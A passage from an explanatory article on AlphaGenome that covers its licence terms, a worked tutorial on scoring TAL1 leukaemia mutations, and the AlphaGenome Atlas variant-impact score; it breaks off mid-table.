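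*PyTorch implementation of AlphaGenome* (Bredikhin, Kjellberg and colleagues, 2026) puts its own code under Apache 2.0 and refers users to DeepMind's model terms. A company may use the code, but it may not load DeepMind's weights into it. Google counts a fine-tuned model as a "derivative" of the original, with the same restrictions, so a seed company, for instance, couldn't use the version that academics have adapted to maize.

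### What "non-commercial" covers

Google restricts the free versions of AlphaGenome by both user and purpose. Companies can't use them at all, even for non-commercial work such as a charity project. Universities can use them, but not for commercial activities or for research on behalf of a company.

Academics also may not share output with a company directly or give it any rights in the output. They may do so "indirectly" through a scientific publication, an open-source release or support for journalism. A university group can describe its predictions in a paper that companies will read, but shouldn't email a spreadsheet of them to a collaborator at a drug company.

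The weights have similar limits. A non-commercial user may share a copy, but must include the model terms and a notice, and mark any changed files. Unless the release is public, the user must also make sure that the recipient is a non-commercial organisation. The model terms therefore don't completely forbid a computing centre such as TACC from passing the weights on to its academic users, but a centre with many users may reasonably prefer not to check each one. Google also bars use of the weights by people who live in countries under a US embargo and by anyone who has lost access to AlphaGenome for breaking the rules.

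The terms forbid researchers from sharing an API key, even with colleagues in the same laboratory, so a group may not put a single key in a shared script. People who use the API for an organisation must tell Google so when they sign up, and Google can ask them to verify their name and employer.

### What Google can change or take back

The API is free for now, but Google can start charging after giving a month's written notice. Google can also change the model terms. Changes normally take effect 14 days after they are posted, or immediately if they are made for legal reasons or relate to how the model works. A user who disagrees has to stop using the model, including any copy already downloaded. Downloading the weights therefore protects a project against an API shutdown but doesn't secure a permanent right to use them. The Apache 2.0 license does give a permanent right to use the code.

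Google can end a user's right to the weights at any time, and not only for breaking the terms. The user then has to delete the weights, any fine-tuned versions and all the output. The API terms also require deletion, but only if Google ends access because of a breach, a legal requirement or a belief that the user's conduct causes harm. In those cases the user also has to make everyone who received the predictions, except scientific journals, delete them.

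This is a small risk for a study that will be finished in a few months. The risk is greater for a project that will spend many years building a public database from AlphaGenome's scores, and such a project should make sure it could replace them with another model's.

Google limits its total liability to $500 under both sets of terms, though in the API terms the cap applies only while the service is free. Under the model terms, users agree to cover Google's costs if their unlawful use or breach of the terms leads to a third-party legal case, unless the law exempts them. Disputes over the weights normally go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. Government bodies other than the US federal government are exempt from the clauses on California law and courts, which may matter to a public university or state laboratory.

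### Training another model on the predictions

Researchers often train one model on another's predictions, for example to make a smaller copy that runs faster. DeepMind did this when it distilled AlphaGenome. Whether outside researchers may do the same depends on where they got the predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Training a model similar to AlphaGenome | Training a different kind of model |
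|---|---|---|
| API, under the June 2025 terms | Barred | Not barred by the training clause |
| API or Atlas, according to the current FAQs | Barred | Barred |
| Downloaded weights, under the December 2025 terms | Probably allowed for non-commercial use, with the same terms attached | Unclear |

The June 2025 API terms bar training models "for predicting the effects of genetic variants similar to AlphaGenome". This clearly rules out using API output to make a rival that predicts gene activity from DNA, but it is less clear how similar a model has to be. For example, DeepMind produced the Atlas's AVI score, which estimates how much a variant matters, by training a small classifier on 18 inputs, ten of them summaries of AlphaGenome's predictions (Switzerland Omics, 2026). If a university built its own classifier of this kind from API output, a cautious lawyer would probably call it similar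 to AlphaGenome, but a geneticist might not, because it would predict the importance of variants rather than tracks from a DNA sequence.

The FAQs bar using API output or Atlas scores to train machine learning models of any kind. The ban covers the bulk files that DeepMind offers for download, including an 88.5-gigabyte table of AVI scores for single-letter changes, which would otherwise make a convenient training set. DeepMind may have tightened the rule since June 2025, or the FAQs may summarise it too broadly. It is safer to assume the broader version applies.

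The opening summary of the model terms bars training machine learning models except where the terms expressly permit it, but the detailed list of restrictions has no separate clause on training. The terms define "derivatives" to include models trained on the output to perform similarly to AlphaGenome, and they let non-commercial users use, modify and distribute derivatives. Google DeepMind adds on the download page that models trained on AlphaGenome's output must carry the model terms, which would make little sense if it banned all such models. Still, no sentence in the model terms plainly permits training one.

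Read literally, the definition of a derivative covers a small copy of AlphaGenome but may not cover a model that uses AlphaGenome's output to learn something quite different, which leaves such a model without obvious permission. DeepMind probably didn't intend to favour copies over new ideas. Fine-tuning is much clearer, because the definition explicitly includes modifications to the weights.

A laboratory that wants to train a model on AlphaGenome's predictions should generate them with the downloaded weights, keep them separate from any predictions it got through the API, and ask DeepMind for written confirmation before releasing the trained model. This won't be possible with AlphaGenome 2 until DeepMind releases its weights. The rules don't prevent researchers from comparing their own model with AlphaGenome, as long as they don't use its predictions for training.

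### Six cases

| Case | Do the free terms allow it? |
|---|---|
| A university project paid for by a drug company | No, if the company commissions the work or gets rights to the predictions. Uncertain for a gift without conditions |
| A biotech employee's unpaid research | No, if it is for the employer. Uncertain if it is a private project |
| A hospital diagnosis | No |
| A table of scores published with a paper | Yes, with a notice |
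| A new model trained on output | Depends on the source of the output and the kind of model |
| A reporter's query | Yes |

The terms don't mention funding, so a drug company's money alone neither permits nor rules out a university project. A typical research contract would probably break the terms, because the sponsor often chooses the question, which makes the work research on behalf of a company. The sponsor also often sees the results before publication and has an option to license inventions, which may give it direct access to the output or rights in it. A donation that leaves the university in full control is easier to defend. It may still not be allowed, because Google also bars use "in connection with any commercial activities", and a strict reader could apply that to a project the donor hopes will help its business.

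European regulators face a similar problem. The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It cites a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that calls this exemption hard to apply, partly because academic and commercial work often overlap in one project. For AlphaGenome, the simplest solution is for the company to license the model through Google Cloud and make the predictions itself.

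**A biotech employee's unpaid research.** A biotech employee can't use the free versions for the company, even if nobody is paid for the work. Both sets of terms allow non-commercial use by individuals, such as a private project at home. However, the opening summary of the model terms mentions only organisations and their affiliated researchers, so individuals' position is less clear for the weights than for the API. The employment contract could also be a problem. Many biotech companies own whatever their scientists invent in the company's field, so the employee might unintentionally give the company rights in the output. Someone who also has an unpaid university post is in a stronger position if the work is for the university and the company has no claim on it.

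Doctors may not use AlphaGenome to diagnose patients, even at a non-profit hospital. Google says the model is intended only for theoretical modelling, and separately bars using it for decisions that affect people's well-being, such as those in healthcare. The outside tests also give medical reasons for caution.

Research on patients is harder to classify. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues used the Atlas before its release to find a suspicious variant in a patient with severe epilepsy. Kahn reports that laboratory experiments then confirmed the predicted effect, and the variant was reclassified as likely pathogenic. DeepMind's paper on the Atlas, according to Kahn, allows for predictions as part of the evidence for a diagnosis, but the API and model terms contain no such allowance. A non-profit hospital can probably use AlphaGenome in a research study to choose which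 variants to test. Putting the score in a patient's diagnostic report would be much harder to reconcile with the terms.

Google lets authors publish a table of AlphaGenome scores with a paper and doesn't claim ownership of the output. They have to include a conspicuous notice that the AlphaGenome Output Terms of Use apply, and state any changes they made to the scores. Google suggests adding a copy of those terms and a text file called "Legally Binding Terms of Use".

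Many journals publish under Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use, and some data repositories require authors to waive their rights altogether. Choosing such a licence doesn't remove Google's restrictions on AlphaGenome scores, so authors should put the scores in a separate file with its own notice and check that the journal or repository will accept it. Companies may read the published scores, but should ask Google for a licence before using them in a product.

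Suppose a university group wants to train a small model that imitates AlphaGenome's splicing predictions and runs on a laptop. It can't use API output for this. It can probably use output from the downloaded weights if it keeps the new model non-commercial and attaches the model terms. It's unclear whether the group could use even that output to train a model for an unrelated task.

Journalism is the one exception to the ban on use by commercial organisations, so a reporter at a profit-making newspaper may look up a variant or run a prediction. A scientist may also give a reporter output for a story. The reporter needs a personal key to use the API, and published predictions need the notice about Google's terms. The exception wouldn't cover a drug company's marketing department writing articles about its own products. A reporter shouldn't present a prediction as medical advice to the person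 whose DNA it concerns.

### What companies have to license

Companies that license AlphaGenome through Google Cloud have their own contract with Google, so their permitted uses may differ from those for the free API and weights. A company should check before signing whether it may keep the predictions after the contract ends, share them with a university partner or use them to train its own models.

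DeepMind hadn't published a price for commercial use when the Atlas came out, as The Next Web noted, and Kohli didn't give reporters the terms. In mid-November, Toolome still described the commercial terms for AlphaGenome 2 as unclear.

The AlphaFold database has much more generous terms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute publish its predicted protein structures under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use if users give credit. A drug company can download the structures, build them into its own software and sell the result without asking DeepMind. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* makes the same contrast, noting that drugmakers will have to license the Atlas.

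DeepMind has been less consistent in how it licenses the AlphaFold models themselves. In 2021 it released the weights of AlphaFold 2 for non-commercial use only, then opened them to companies about six months later. In 2024 it released the weights of AlphaFold 3, again for non-commercial use only. AlphaGenome's terms are therefore closer to those of AlphaFold 3 than to those of the free AlphaFold database. DeepMind could relax AlphaGenome's terms, as it did for AlphaFold 2, but it hasn't announced plans to do so.

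### Should AlphaGenome be more open?

Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Kahn that tools like the Atlas are most valuable when they are "open and plugged into the wider data ecosystem". He welcomed the release and didn't criticise its licence, but the licence would complicate his institute's plan to add the AVI score to its Variant Effect Predictor, which companies and hospital laboratories use as well as academics. Under the free terms, companies couldn't use the score without a licence and hospitals couldn't use it for diagnosis. The institute would have to separate the score from its unrestricted data or negotiate different terms with DeepMind.

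Another argument concerns fairness, because AlphaGenome was trained on data from large public research projects, and the same kind of public data helped show that the Atlas works. Taxpayers who funded the experiments might reasonably expect a small biotech company working on a rare disease to benefit from the results without paying Google. But the experimental data are still available from their original sources, and Google is charging for what it added.

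Google DeepMind presents free academic access and paid commercial access as a way to make the Atlas's knowledge widely available, but its announcement doesn't explain why companies should pay. Kohli's remark about reaching the map through a browser doesn't apply to researchers at companies without a licence. He also has a stake in commercial access, because Google DeepMind lists him as both its vice-president for science and chief scientist of Google Cloud, which sells the licences.

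Cost is one possible justification. Scoring 9 billion variants with the full million letters would take a single H100 about 125 years. At a retail price of about $11 an hour, that is roughly $12 million, though Google probably paid much less because it owns its hardware and can reuse the prediction for each unchanged sequence. Storing and serving a petabyte of data adds to the cost. These sums are large for a university, but Google could afford them.

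Commercial strategy is a more likely reason. Scientific American mentions reports that the decision to make AlphaFold's database free led to recent upheaval at DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis's move to its parent company, Alphabet. If those reports are right, DeepMind had a strong incentive not to give away another valuable database to drug companies. Licence income could also help pay for later models that academics use for free, although DeepMind hasn't committed to spending the money that way.

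Charging companies is common in this field. CADD and SpliceAI, two older tools for scoring variants, are also free for academics, but companies need a licence. Some good alternatives have fewer restrictions. Toolome lists two models as open source and available for commercial use: Enformer, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGenome, and Evo 2, a DNA model from another group.

The bar on clinical use has a different justification. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that the predictions can point researchers in the right direction but aren't "the universal truth". A hospital that treated a high score as a diagnosis could harm a patient, even if the model had an open licence like the AlphaFold database's.

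The case for the training restrictions is weaker, at least for academics. The restrictions protect Google from a competitor that copies AlphaGenome cheaply, but a ban on commercial use of the copies would already provide most of that protection. Barring all training on API output also stops universities from building non-commercial tools that don't compete with AlphaGenome. DeepMind could solve much of this problem without losing any licence income by stating clearly that non-commercial researchers may train models on the output if they release those models under the same terms.

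## Scoring one mutation, step by step

Scoring a variant takes only a few lines of code, but choosing the wrong position, tissue or comparison usually produces a plausible number instead of an error message. A group of mutations from T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (T-ALL), a cancer of the blood and bone marrow, is a good example because laboratories had already worked out what they do. The mutations are in non-coding DNA near TAL1, a gene that can drive the cancer when it is too active.

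### What laboratories had already found

About 30% of childhood T-ALL cases have abnormal TAL1 activity, according to *Reactivation of a TAL1 progenitor cell enhancer region by non-coding somatic variants*. Some of these patients have a mutation about 7,500 letters upstream of the start of TAL1. These mutations, which Marc Mansour and colleagues described in *Science* in 2014, add a few letters and create a binding site for MYB, a transcription factor. The site becomes a new enhancer, which switches TAL1 on.

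Later studies found more patients with mutations at the same site and identified two other places where mutations raise TAL1 expression. One is inside the gene, in an intron (a piece that the cell cuts out of the RNA). The other is downstream, about 20,000 letters from the gene's start.

Google DeepMind's *Example analysis workflow*, a tutorial on these mutations, lists 32 entries from patients and cell lines. Of these, 28 are at the upstream site, with 12 different changes among them. The most common change replaces a C with AACC. Most of the entries that show the letters just before that C give them as TTA, so TTAC becomes TTAAACC. All 12 changes produce the sequence AAC, which is absent from TTAC and is the core of the pattern that MYB usually binds.

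The main example in the *Nature* paper is a smaller change at this site, from C to ACG, which turns TTAC into TTAACG. The tutorial lists four patients with this change.

### Entering the variant

The user describes a variant by its chromosome, position, original letters and new letters, then chooses how much surrounding DNA to include. This code scores the C-to-ACG mutation with the original AlphaGenome, using the full million letters. It works once the user has imported the package and connected to the model as `dna_model`.

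```python
variant = genome.Variant(
    chromosome='chr1', position=47239296,
    reference_bases='C', alternate_bases='ACG')

scores = dna_model.score_variant(
    interval=variant.reference_interval.resize(2**20),
    variant=variant,
    variant_scorers=[
        variant_scorers.RECOMMENDED_VARIANT_SCORERS['RNA_SEQ']])

table = variant_scorers.tidy_scores([scores])
table.query('gene_name == "TAL1" and ontology_curie == "CL:0001059"')
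```

The position has to come from hg38, the version of the human reference genome that AlphaGenome uses. Many older papers use hg19, where the same number can point to a different place. Google DeepMind recommends converting old positions with a tool called LiftOver.

The clearest sign of a wrong genome version is that the original letter in the paper differs from the letter at that position in hg38. The user has to check this because the prediction function inserts the original letters it receives even if they don't match the genome. A single letter will match at a wrong position about a quarter of the time, so it is safer to compare about ten letters on each side as well.

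The tutorial's list seems to contain an error of this kind. Position 47,239,295 is a C in one patient's entry and an A in three others. They can't all match the reference genome, but the code doesn't check. For any mismatched entry, the "unchanged" prediction is for a sequence that isn't in the reference.

Counting conventions cause smaller errors. The software numbers variant positions from 1 but the ends of intervals from 0, so a user who copies a number from one to the other can be off by one letter. The same insertion can also often be written in more than one way, and the package's `normalize_variant()` function converts the variant to a standard form.

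DNA has two strands, and TAL1 is on the reverse one, so the "upstream" mutations have higher position numbers than the gene. AlphaGenome takes letters from the forward strand, but a paper about TAL1 may print the gene's own strand, where the forward strand's ACG appears as CGT. If the paper gives the original letter as G and the reference genome has C at that position, the paper's letters probably come from the reverse strand.

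The strand also matters when choosing RNA tracks. Many tissues have one RNA track for each strand, and TAL1's RNA appears on the reverse-strand track. A user who looks at the forward track may see a flat line even though the gene is active.

### Choosing the tissue and tracks

The code `CL:0001059` stands for a common myeloid progenitor, an immature blood cell that carries a surface protein called CD34. T-ALL starts in cells that are developing into T cells, so the match isn't exact, but Avsec and colleagues chose this track as the closest one available. They also repeated the analysis on every RNA track. The difference between the cancer mutations and random changes was largest in relevant tissues, such as the thymus (where T cells mature) and immature blood cells. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a lucky choice of track.

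A more familiar cell line could have given a misleading result. JBrowse's own TAL1 example compares two such lines, K562 and GM12878. TAL1 is already on in K562, which comes from a different leukaemia, so a new enhancer might add little. In GM12878, a line of immune cells, TAL1 is off, and the cells may lack the proteins needed to switch it on.

A track from Jurkat cells has a subtler problem, although the cells are a T-ALL line and would seem ideal. They carry one of the upstream insertions, but AlphaGenome's training pairs each measurement with the reference sequence. A model trained on Jurkat data could therefore learn to predict an active enhancer from DNA without the insertion.

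Some tissues have no suitable track for a particular measurement. *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, a study of bowel cancer, found no colon tracks for CAGE, a method that measures where genes start. It used all 546 available CAGE tracks instead, then checked that tracks from related tissues gave similar results. No DNA contact map exists for the CD34 cells, so Avsec and colleagues averaged the maps from other tissues. Such averages can show that a variant has a general effect but can hide an effect that occurs in only one tissue.

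The tissue name in the results table shows which track the score came from. AlphaGenome 2 also labels each track as "observed" if the measurement was in its training data, "imputed_supported" if the model can infer it from another measurement in the same tissue or cell type, and "imputed_exploratory" if nobody has tested that kind of prediction. An exploratory track alone isn't enough to justify an expensive experiment.

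Users should pick the gene and track before looking at the scores, because searching a long table for the largest number will turn up something that looks impressive. An example in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* produces a table of 121,956 rows.

### Comparing the two predictions

It helps to plot the difference between the predictions for the mutated and original sequences along the DNA before reducing it to a score. In the tutorial, users request predictions of RNA, DNA accessibility and histone marks, which are chemical tags that tend to accompany active or silent DNA. This table gives the *Nature* paper's predictions for the C-to-ACG mutation.

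| Track | What it usually indicates | Predicted change | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3K27ac and H3K4me1 | An active enhancer | Up | At the mutation |
| H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 | Silenced DNA | Down | Near the start of TAL1 |
| H3K36me3 | A gene that the cell is copying into RNA | Up | Along TAL1 |
| RNA | Gene expression | Up | TAL1 |

The June 2025 preprint also listed an increase in H3K4me3, a mark of active promoters (the DNA at the start of active genes), at the mutation. The *Nature* paper leaves this out. For the longer insertion in Jurkat cells, the tutorial shows H3K4me3 rising near the start of TAL1, as one would expect if the gene became more active. DNA accessibility also rises there.

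Together, the six predictions describe a new enhancer that activates a gene 7,500 letters away. They aren't independent evidence, because they all come from one model trained on data in which these marks usually rise and fall together. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicted a new enhancer, it would probably make matching errors in several tracks.

Laboratory evidence supports some of the predictions more directly than others. Experiments had found a new enhancer at this position, which fits the predicted rise in H3K27ac and H3K4me1. For the other three marks, the *Nature* paper says only that the predictions agree with the predicted rise in TAL1 RNA. This agreement shows that the model's predictions are consistent with each other, but not that those marks change in patients' cells.

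A large change at the mutation but none at the gene is a reason for more caution. The variant may affect a different gene, or AlphaGenome may have missed a real connection between the enhancer and the gene. The score table covers every gene that lies completely within the million letters, so checking TAL1's neighbours takes little extra work.

### Calculating the scores

Avsec and colleagues describe the scoring formulas in the preprint, and Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the exact constants for AlphaGenome 2, which uses the same basic method.

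**Gene expression**

expression score = ln(A + 0.001) − ln(R + 0.001)

R is the average predicted RNA signal for the reference sequence, and A is the average for the altered one. Both averages cover the gene's exons, the pieces the cell can keep in the finished RNA. Adding 0.001 avoids taking the natural logarithm (ln) of zero and makes changes between very small values count for less. A positive score means the variant raises expression.

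**DNA accessibility**

accessibility score = log₂[(A + 1) / (R + 1)]

Here A and R are the total predicted signals for the altered and reference sequences in a 501-letter window centred on the variant. The logarithm is to base 2, so a score of 1 means the signal roughly doubles and −1 means it roughly halves. Histone marks use the same formula with a 2,001-letter window, because some marks spread over a wider area. For an insertion, the software takes the highest value among the added letters so that the two windows line up.

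**Splicing**

splicing score = S + U + J/5

S is the largest change, anywhere in the gene, in the predicted probability that a position is a cutting point. U is the largest change in how often the cell uses a cutting point, as a fraction between 0 and 1. J is the largest absolute value of ln(a) − ln(r), where r and a are the predicted amounts of RNA with a particular join between pieces, for the reference and altered sequences. Dividing J by 5 brings it to about the same scale as S and U. The combined score can't be negative, so it measures the size of the disruption but not its direction. Most variants score between 0 and 6, according to Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect*.

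The splicing formula applies only to genes that overlap the variant. The upstream TAL1 mutations are outside the gene, so they have no splicing score for TAL1. The software reports such cases as "NaN", short for "not a number". Replacing these with zeros would make a missing score look like a prediction of no effect.

Avsec and colleagues present the TAL1 scores as a chart, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the average signal over TAL1's exons is 0.200 for the reference sequence and 0.500 for the mutated one. The expression score is

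ln(0.501) − ln(0.201) = 0.91

Reversing the logarithm gives e^0.91 ≈ 2.5, so the model predicts about two and a half times as much TAL1 RNA.

The *Nature* paper gives a score for a real variant in another gene, APOL4. In colon tissue, changing an A to a C scores −1.52, which means a predicted fall in expression to about 22% of its original level. People with the C version do have lower APOL4 expression. The measured effect, −0.709, is on a different scale, so only the direction can be compared.

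A large score can be misleading when a gene is barely active, because the cell might make almost none of its RNA with or without the mutation. Suppose another gene's average signal rises from 0.0005 to 0.004. Its score is ln(0.005) − ln(0.0015) = 1.20, higher than TAL1's 0.91 in the example above, although the increase in signal is about 86 times smaller.

AlphaGenome's "active allele" scores help to catch this. For expression, the score is the larger of A and R, which would be 0.500 for TAL1 and 0.004 for the other gene. A low level both before and after the mutation is a better reason for doubt than a low reference level alone, because a cancer mutation can switch on a gene that is normally silent.

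### Comparing the score with other variants

A score of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing what other variants score. The original AlphaGenome provides a quantile score, which ranks a variant against 348,126 common single-letter variants on chromosome 22. Common variants are a useful comparison because most are unlikely to have large harmful effects.

For expression and other measurements that can go up or down, the quantile score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 is the middle of the ranking, and a score above 0.99 is higher than those of about 99.5% of common variants. Another 0.5% score below −0.99, so about 1% of common variants pass a cut-off of 0.99 in either direction. For any one gene, an ordinary common variant would therefore pass in six or seven of the 667 human RNA tracks on average, and a user who checks every track will find some "extreme" results by chance.

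A high rank also doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* kept only predictions with quantile scores above 0.99 or below −0.99. The median raw score for the predicted RNA changes was −0.0069, a fall of about 0.7%, which the study describes as negligible. Both scores are worth reporting, because the quantile score measures how unusual the prediction is and the raw score measures how large it is.

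AlphaGenome 2 gives only raw scores, so its users need to choose their own comparison variants. The TAL1 analysis shows a good way to do this. Avsec and colleagues compared each cancer insertion with other sequences of the same length at the same position, using every possible sequence for short insertions and 100 random ones for longer insertions. They compared the single-letter mutation in the intron with the other possible letters at that position.

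AlphaGenome predicted larger increases in TAL1 expression for the cancer mutations than for these controls. This suggests that the particular letters matter, not just the disturbance to the DNA at this site. Each control is the same distance from TAL1 as the mutation it is compared with, which makes the comparison fairer. AlphaGenome tends to underestimate the effects of very distant enhancers, so comparing scores at very different distances from a gene can be misleading.

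The tutorial generates only three controls for each listed mutation to save time. That is enough to learn the procedure but not to support a finding, because a mutation with no special effect would outscore all three random controls a quarter of the time. With 100 controls, it would outscore them all only about 1% of the time.

Avsec and colleagues also made a heat map of the scores for expression, accessibility, histone marks and DNA contacts. The cancer mutations formed a different pattern from the controls. The colours don't show how large the effects are, though, because they rescaled each track's scores so that the smallest became 0 and the largest became 1, and even a track with only tiny changes would fill the whole colour range.

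A low score doesn't show that a variant is harmless. AlphaGenome may lack the right cell type, miss a distant enhancer or have no data on cells responding to an infection or drug. More than half of the GTEx variants had weak scores, although they very probably do alter expression. A low score is a reason to test other variants first, but not to rule this one out, especially when a patient's genetic evidence strongly implicates it.

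### Finding the letters that matter

The scores suggest that the mutation activates TAL1 but not how. To find out, the user can change each nearby letter in turn and see how the prediction responds, a method called in silico mutagenesis. At each position, the software tries the three other possible letters and scores each change as if it were a separate variant. It then calculates

contribution = −(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

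where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for the three replacements. Suppose that replacing one letter of the MYB site gives TAL1 expression scores of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7. The letter's contribution is 0.6, which means that it helps to raise expression. A letter that can change without affecting the prediction has a contribution near zero.

Doing this for both the reference and the mutated DNA is important. In the reference sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of the TAL1 mutation had a predicted effect on the gene's expression, so a user who checked only the reference would conclude that the site does nothing. In the mutated sequence, the important letters formed a MYB binding pattern at the mutation site and contributed to TAL1 expression, DNA accessibility and H3K27ac.

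Covering 40 letters on each side takes about 240 variant scores per sequence. On an H100 chip, both sequences take a few minutes.

Changing one letter at a time can miss sites that can substitute for each other. The Jurkat insertion contains both AAC and GTT, and GTT reads as AAC on the other strand, so the insertion may create two MYB sites. If either site alone were enough to activate TAL1, breaking one would have little effect, and both might look unimportant. Changing letters in both sites at once would test this.

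The user then compares the important letters with a database of known binding patterns. Avsec and colleagues used a MYB pattern from UniPROBE, a database of measurements of how proteins bind to DNA. A match doesn't prove which protein binds, because related transcription factors often recognise similar patterns. The user should at least check that the relevant cell type makes the protein.

Avsec and colleagues also found a second pattern near the mutation that resembles a binding site for the ETS family of transcription factors. Changing this pattern affected the prediction for TAL1 only when the mutation was present. They say the pattern's role is unknown.

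### Planning a laboratory test

The MYB result shows that AlphaGenome can reconstruct a real disease mechanism from DNA sequence, even though nobody trained it on experiments comparing DNA with and without the mutation. The result also makes TAL1 a useful check on a new user's code. If the C-to-ACG mutation doesn't raise predicted TAL1 expression in the CD34 cells, the user has probably made a mistake with the position, strand or track.

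But the developers chose this example already knowing which gene to look at, which direction of change to expect and roughly which cells mattered. A researcher with a new variant often knows none of these. One success also can't show how often the model predicts a convincing enhancer where none exists. Estimating that requires testing many variants, including ones that turn out to do nothing, and recording the predictions before anyone sees the laboratory results.

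The ETS-like pattern is a better test of whether AlphaGenome can be used to discover something new. A laboratory could start with T-ALL cells that already have the C-to-ACG mutation, or add it to suitable cells, and then edit the letters of the ETS-like pattern without changing the MYB site. AlphaGenome predicts that this edit will change TAL1 expression. The laboratory would also need to edit nearby letters with contributions near zero, to check that the editing itself doesn't change the gene's expression.

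Before starting, the team should write down the gene, cell type, expected direction and smallest change that would count as a success. It should then measure TAL1 RNA directly. A reporter assay would be cheaper and could show whether the isolated DNA fragment acts as an enhancer, but not whether the enhancer affects TAL1 from 7,500 letters away.

If TAL1 expression changes as predicted, the team could test which ETS-family proteins bind to the site to look for the one responsible. If it doesn't change, the cause could be a false prediction or a poor choice of cells. Removing the MYB site from the same cells would help distinguish between these two causes, because earlier experiments indicate that this should reduce TAL1 expression. If it does, the cells are suitable and the ETS-like prediction is probably wrong.

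## Ranking variants across the whole genome with the Atlas

Scoring a single mutation works when a researcher already suspects a particular one. But a geneticist who sequences a patient's whole genome may have thousands of candidates and no idea which to examine first. DeepMind built AlphaGenome Atlas for this situation. Besides the stored predictions, it gives every possible single-letter change an overall score, called the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score.

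### Why compute everything in advance

At one second per variant, scoring 9 billion variants one after another would take about 285 years. A thousand chips running in parallel would take three and a half months, but few universities could spare that many, and it would be wasteful for each laboratory to repeat the same calculations. Having every score also lets researchers rank variants, because they can't know that a variant is in the top 1% without scoring the rest.

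Kahn reports that the Atlas paper gives an average of about 27,000 predictions per variant. Nearly half are "active allele" scores. For nine billion variants, that makes about 243 trillion predictions. The database takes up 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes), or about four bytes per prediction, and is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database.

Hardly anyone will want to download the whole Atlas. The no-code website shows a variant's predicted effects in particular tissues, and laboratories that prefer to work on their own machines can download summaries, including a 20.6-gigabyte file of splicing scores.

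Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the Atlas could streamline his laboratory's work. "We literally can just look up everything," he said. Sebat isn't among the contributors or advisers DeepMind thanks, so his praise is more independent than most. But he was praising the Atlas's convenience, and its usefulness also depends on how accurate the predictions are.

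The September release contains the original AlphaGenome's predictions. Replacing them with predictions from AlphaGenome 2 would mean repeating the whole computation.

### How the AVI score combines the evidence

Nobody can read 27,000 predictions for each of several thousand variants, so the AVI score condenses each variant's predictions into ten inputs and adds eight from other sources. Switzerland Omics lists these in its account of the paper.

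| Evidence | Inputs |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome's predictions | Ten summaries, covering DNA accessibility, transcription factors, histone marks, where RNA starts and ends, gene expression, splicing and DNA contacts |
| Damage to the protein | The AlphaMissense score, and three flags for variants that cut the protein short or shift how the cell reads it, remove its start signal or remove its stop signal |
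| Evolutionary conservation | Two measures of how little each letter differs between mammals |
| Type of variant | Two flags, for insertions and deletions |

Missense variants swap one of a protein's building blocks for another, and AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model from 2023, estimates how likely each swap is to be harmful. AlphaGenome can't do this, because a cell may make the usual amount of RNA from a gene and still produce a broken protein. The conservation measures work for any part of the genome. If a letter has stayed the same in most mammals for tens of millions of years, changes to it have probably tended to harm the animals that carried them.

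The score multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight and adds up the results:

raw score = (g₁ + v₁)x₁ + (g₂ + v₂)x₂ + … + (g₁₆ + v₁₆)x₁₆ + c

The x values are the 16 inputs other than the two flags for insertions and deletions. Each g is a weight that is the same for every variant. Each v is an extra weight that a small neural network computes from all 18 inputs for that variant, so a strong splicing prediction can count for more in one variant than in another. The last term, c, sets the baseline and includes an adjustment for insertions and deletions. DeepMind trained six slightly different versions and averages their raw scores.

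Training required examples of both impactful and neutral variants. DeepMind labeled variants by frequency rather than by doctors' classifications, because natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. It took variants from gnomAD, a large database of human genetic variation, and looked up each one's frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. It labeled variants below 0.1% "proxy impactful" and the rest "proxy neutral".

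Some letter changes happen much more often than others, depending on the letters next to them. DeepMind therefore balanced the two groups so that each had the same mix of changes with the same neighbouring letters. Otherwise the model could have learned to recognise frequent mutations instead of harmless ones.

The labels are still rough. Most rare variants are rare only because they arose recently. The single-letter change behind sickle cell disease falls on the neutral side of the cut-off because it is far more common than 0.1% in people of African ancestry, where a single copy helps protect against malaria. Selection also does little to remove variants that cause illness only after people have had children, so someone studying Alzheimer's disease should probably rely less on the AVI score and more on the underlying tissue predictions.

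Finally, DeepMind converts the raw score into a rank:

AVI = −10 log₁₀(p)

Here p is the share of all possible single-letter changes that score at least as high. An AVI of 10 puts a change in the top 10%, 20 in the top 1% and 30 in the top 0.1%. There are 9 billion possible changes, so even the top 0.1% contains 9 million.

The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* explains that variants with a higher AVI are more likely to cause disease, though this is only a rough tendency. The scale doesn't give a probability of disease, so an AVI of 20 doesn't mean a 99% chance. It also doesn't give the number of variants in one person that will pass a cut-off. In a random sample of 4 million possible changes, about 40,000 would have an AVI of 20 or more. A real genome should have fewer, because most of its variants are common, and DeepMind trained the model to score common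 variants low.

The Atlas also uses a method called SHAP to divide each score among its inputs. SHAP measures how much the score changes when each input is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. These contributions add up to the difference between the variant's score and a baseline. Two variants with the same AVI can have quite different breakdowns. A laboratory has a much better idea of what to test when the score comes mostly from splicing than when it comes mostly from conservation.

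### How well AVI picks out harmful variants

DeepMind tested whether AVI could separate harmful from harmless variants in ClinVar. Agentpedia gives these results from the paper.

| Kind of single-letter variant | AVI | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| In introns | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| In coding DNA, without changing the protein | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
| In the non-coding end of the RNA | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
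| In the non-coding start of the RNA | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |
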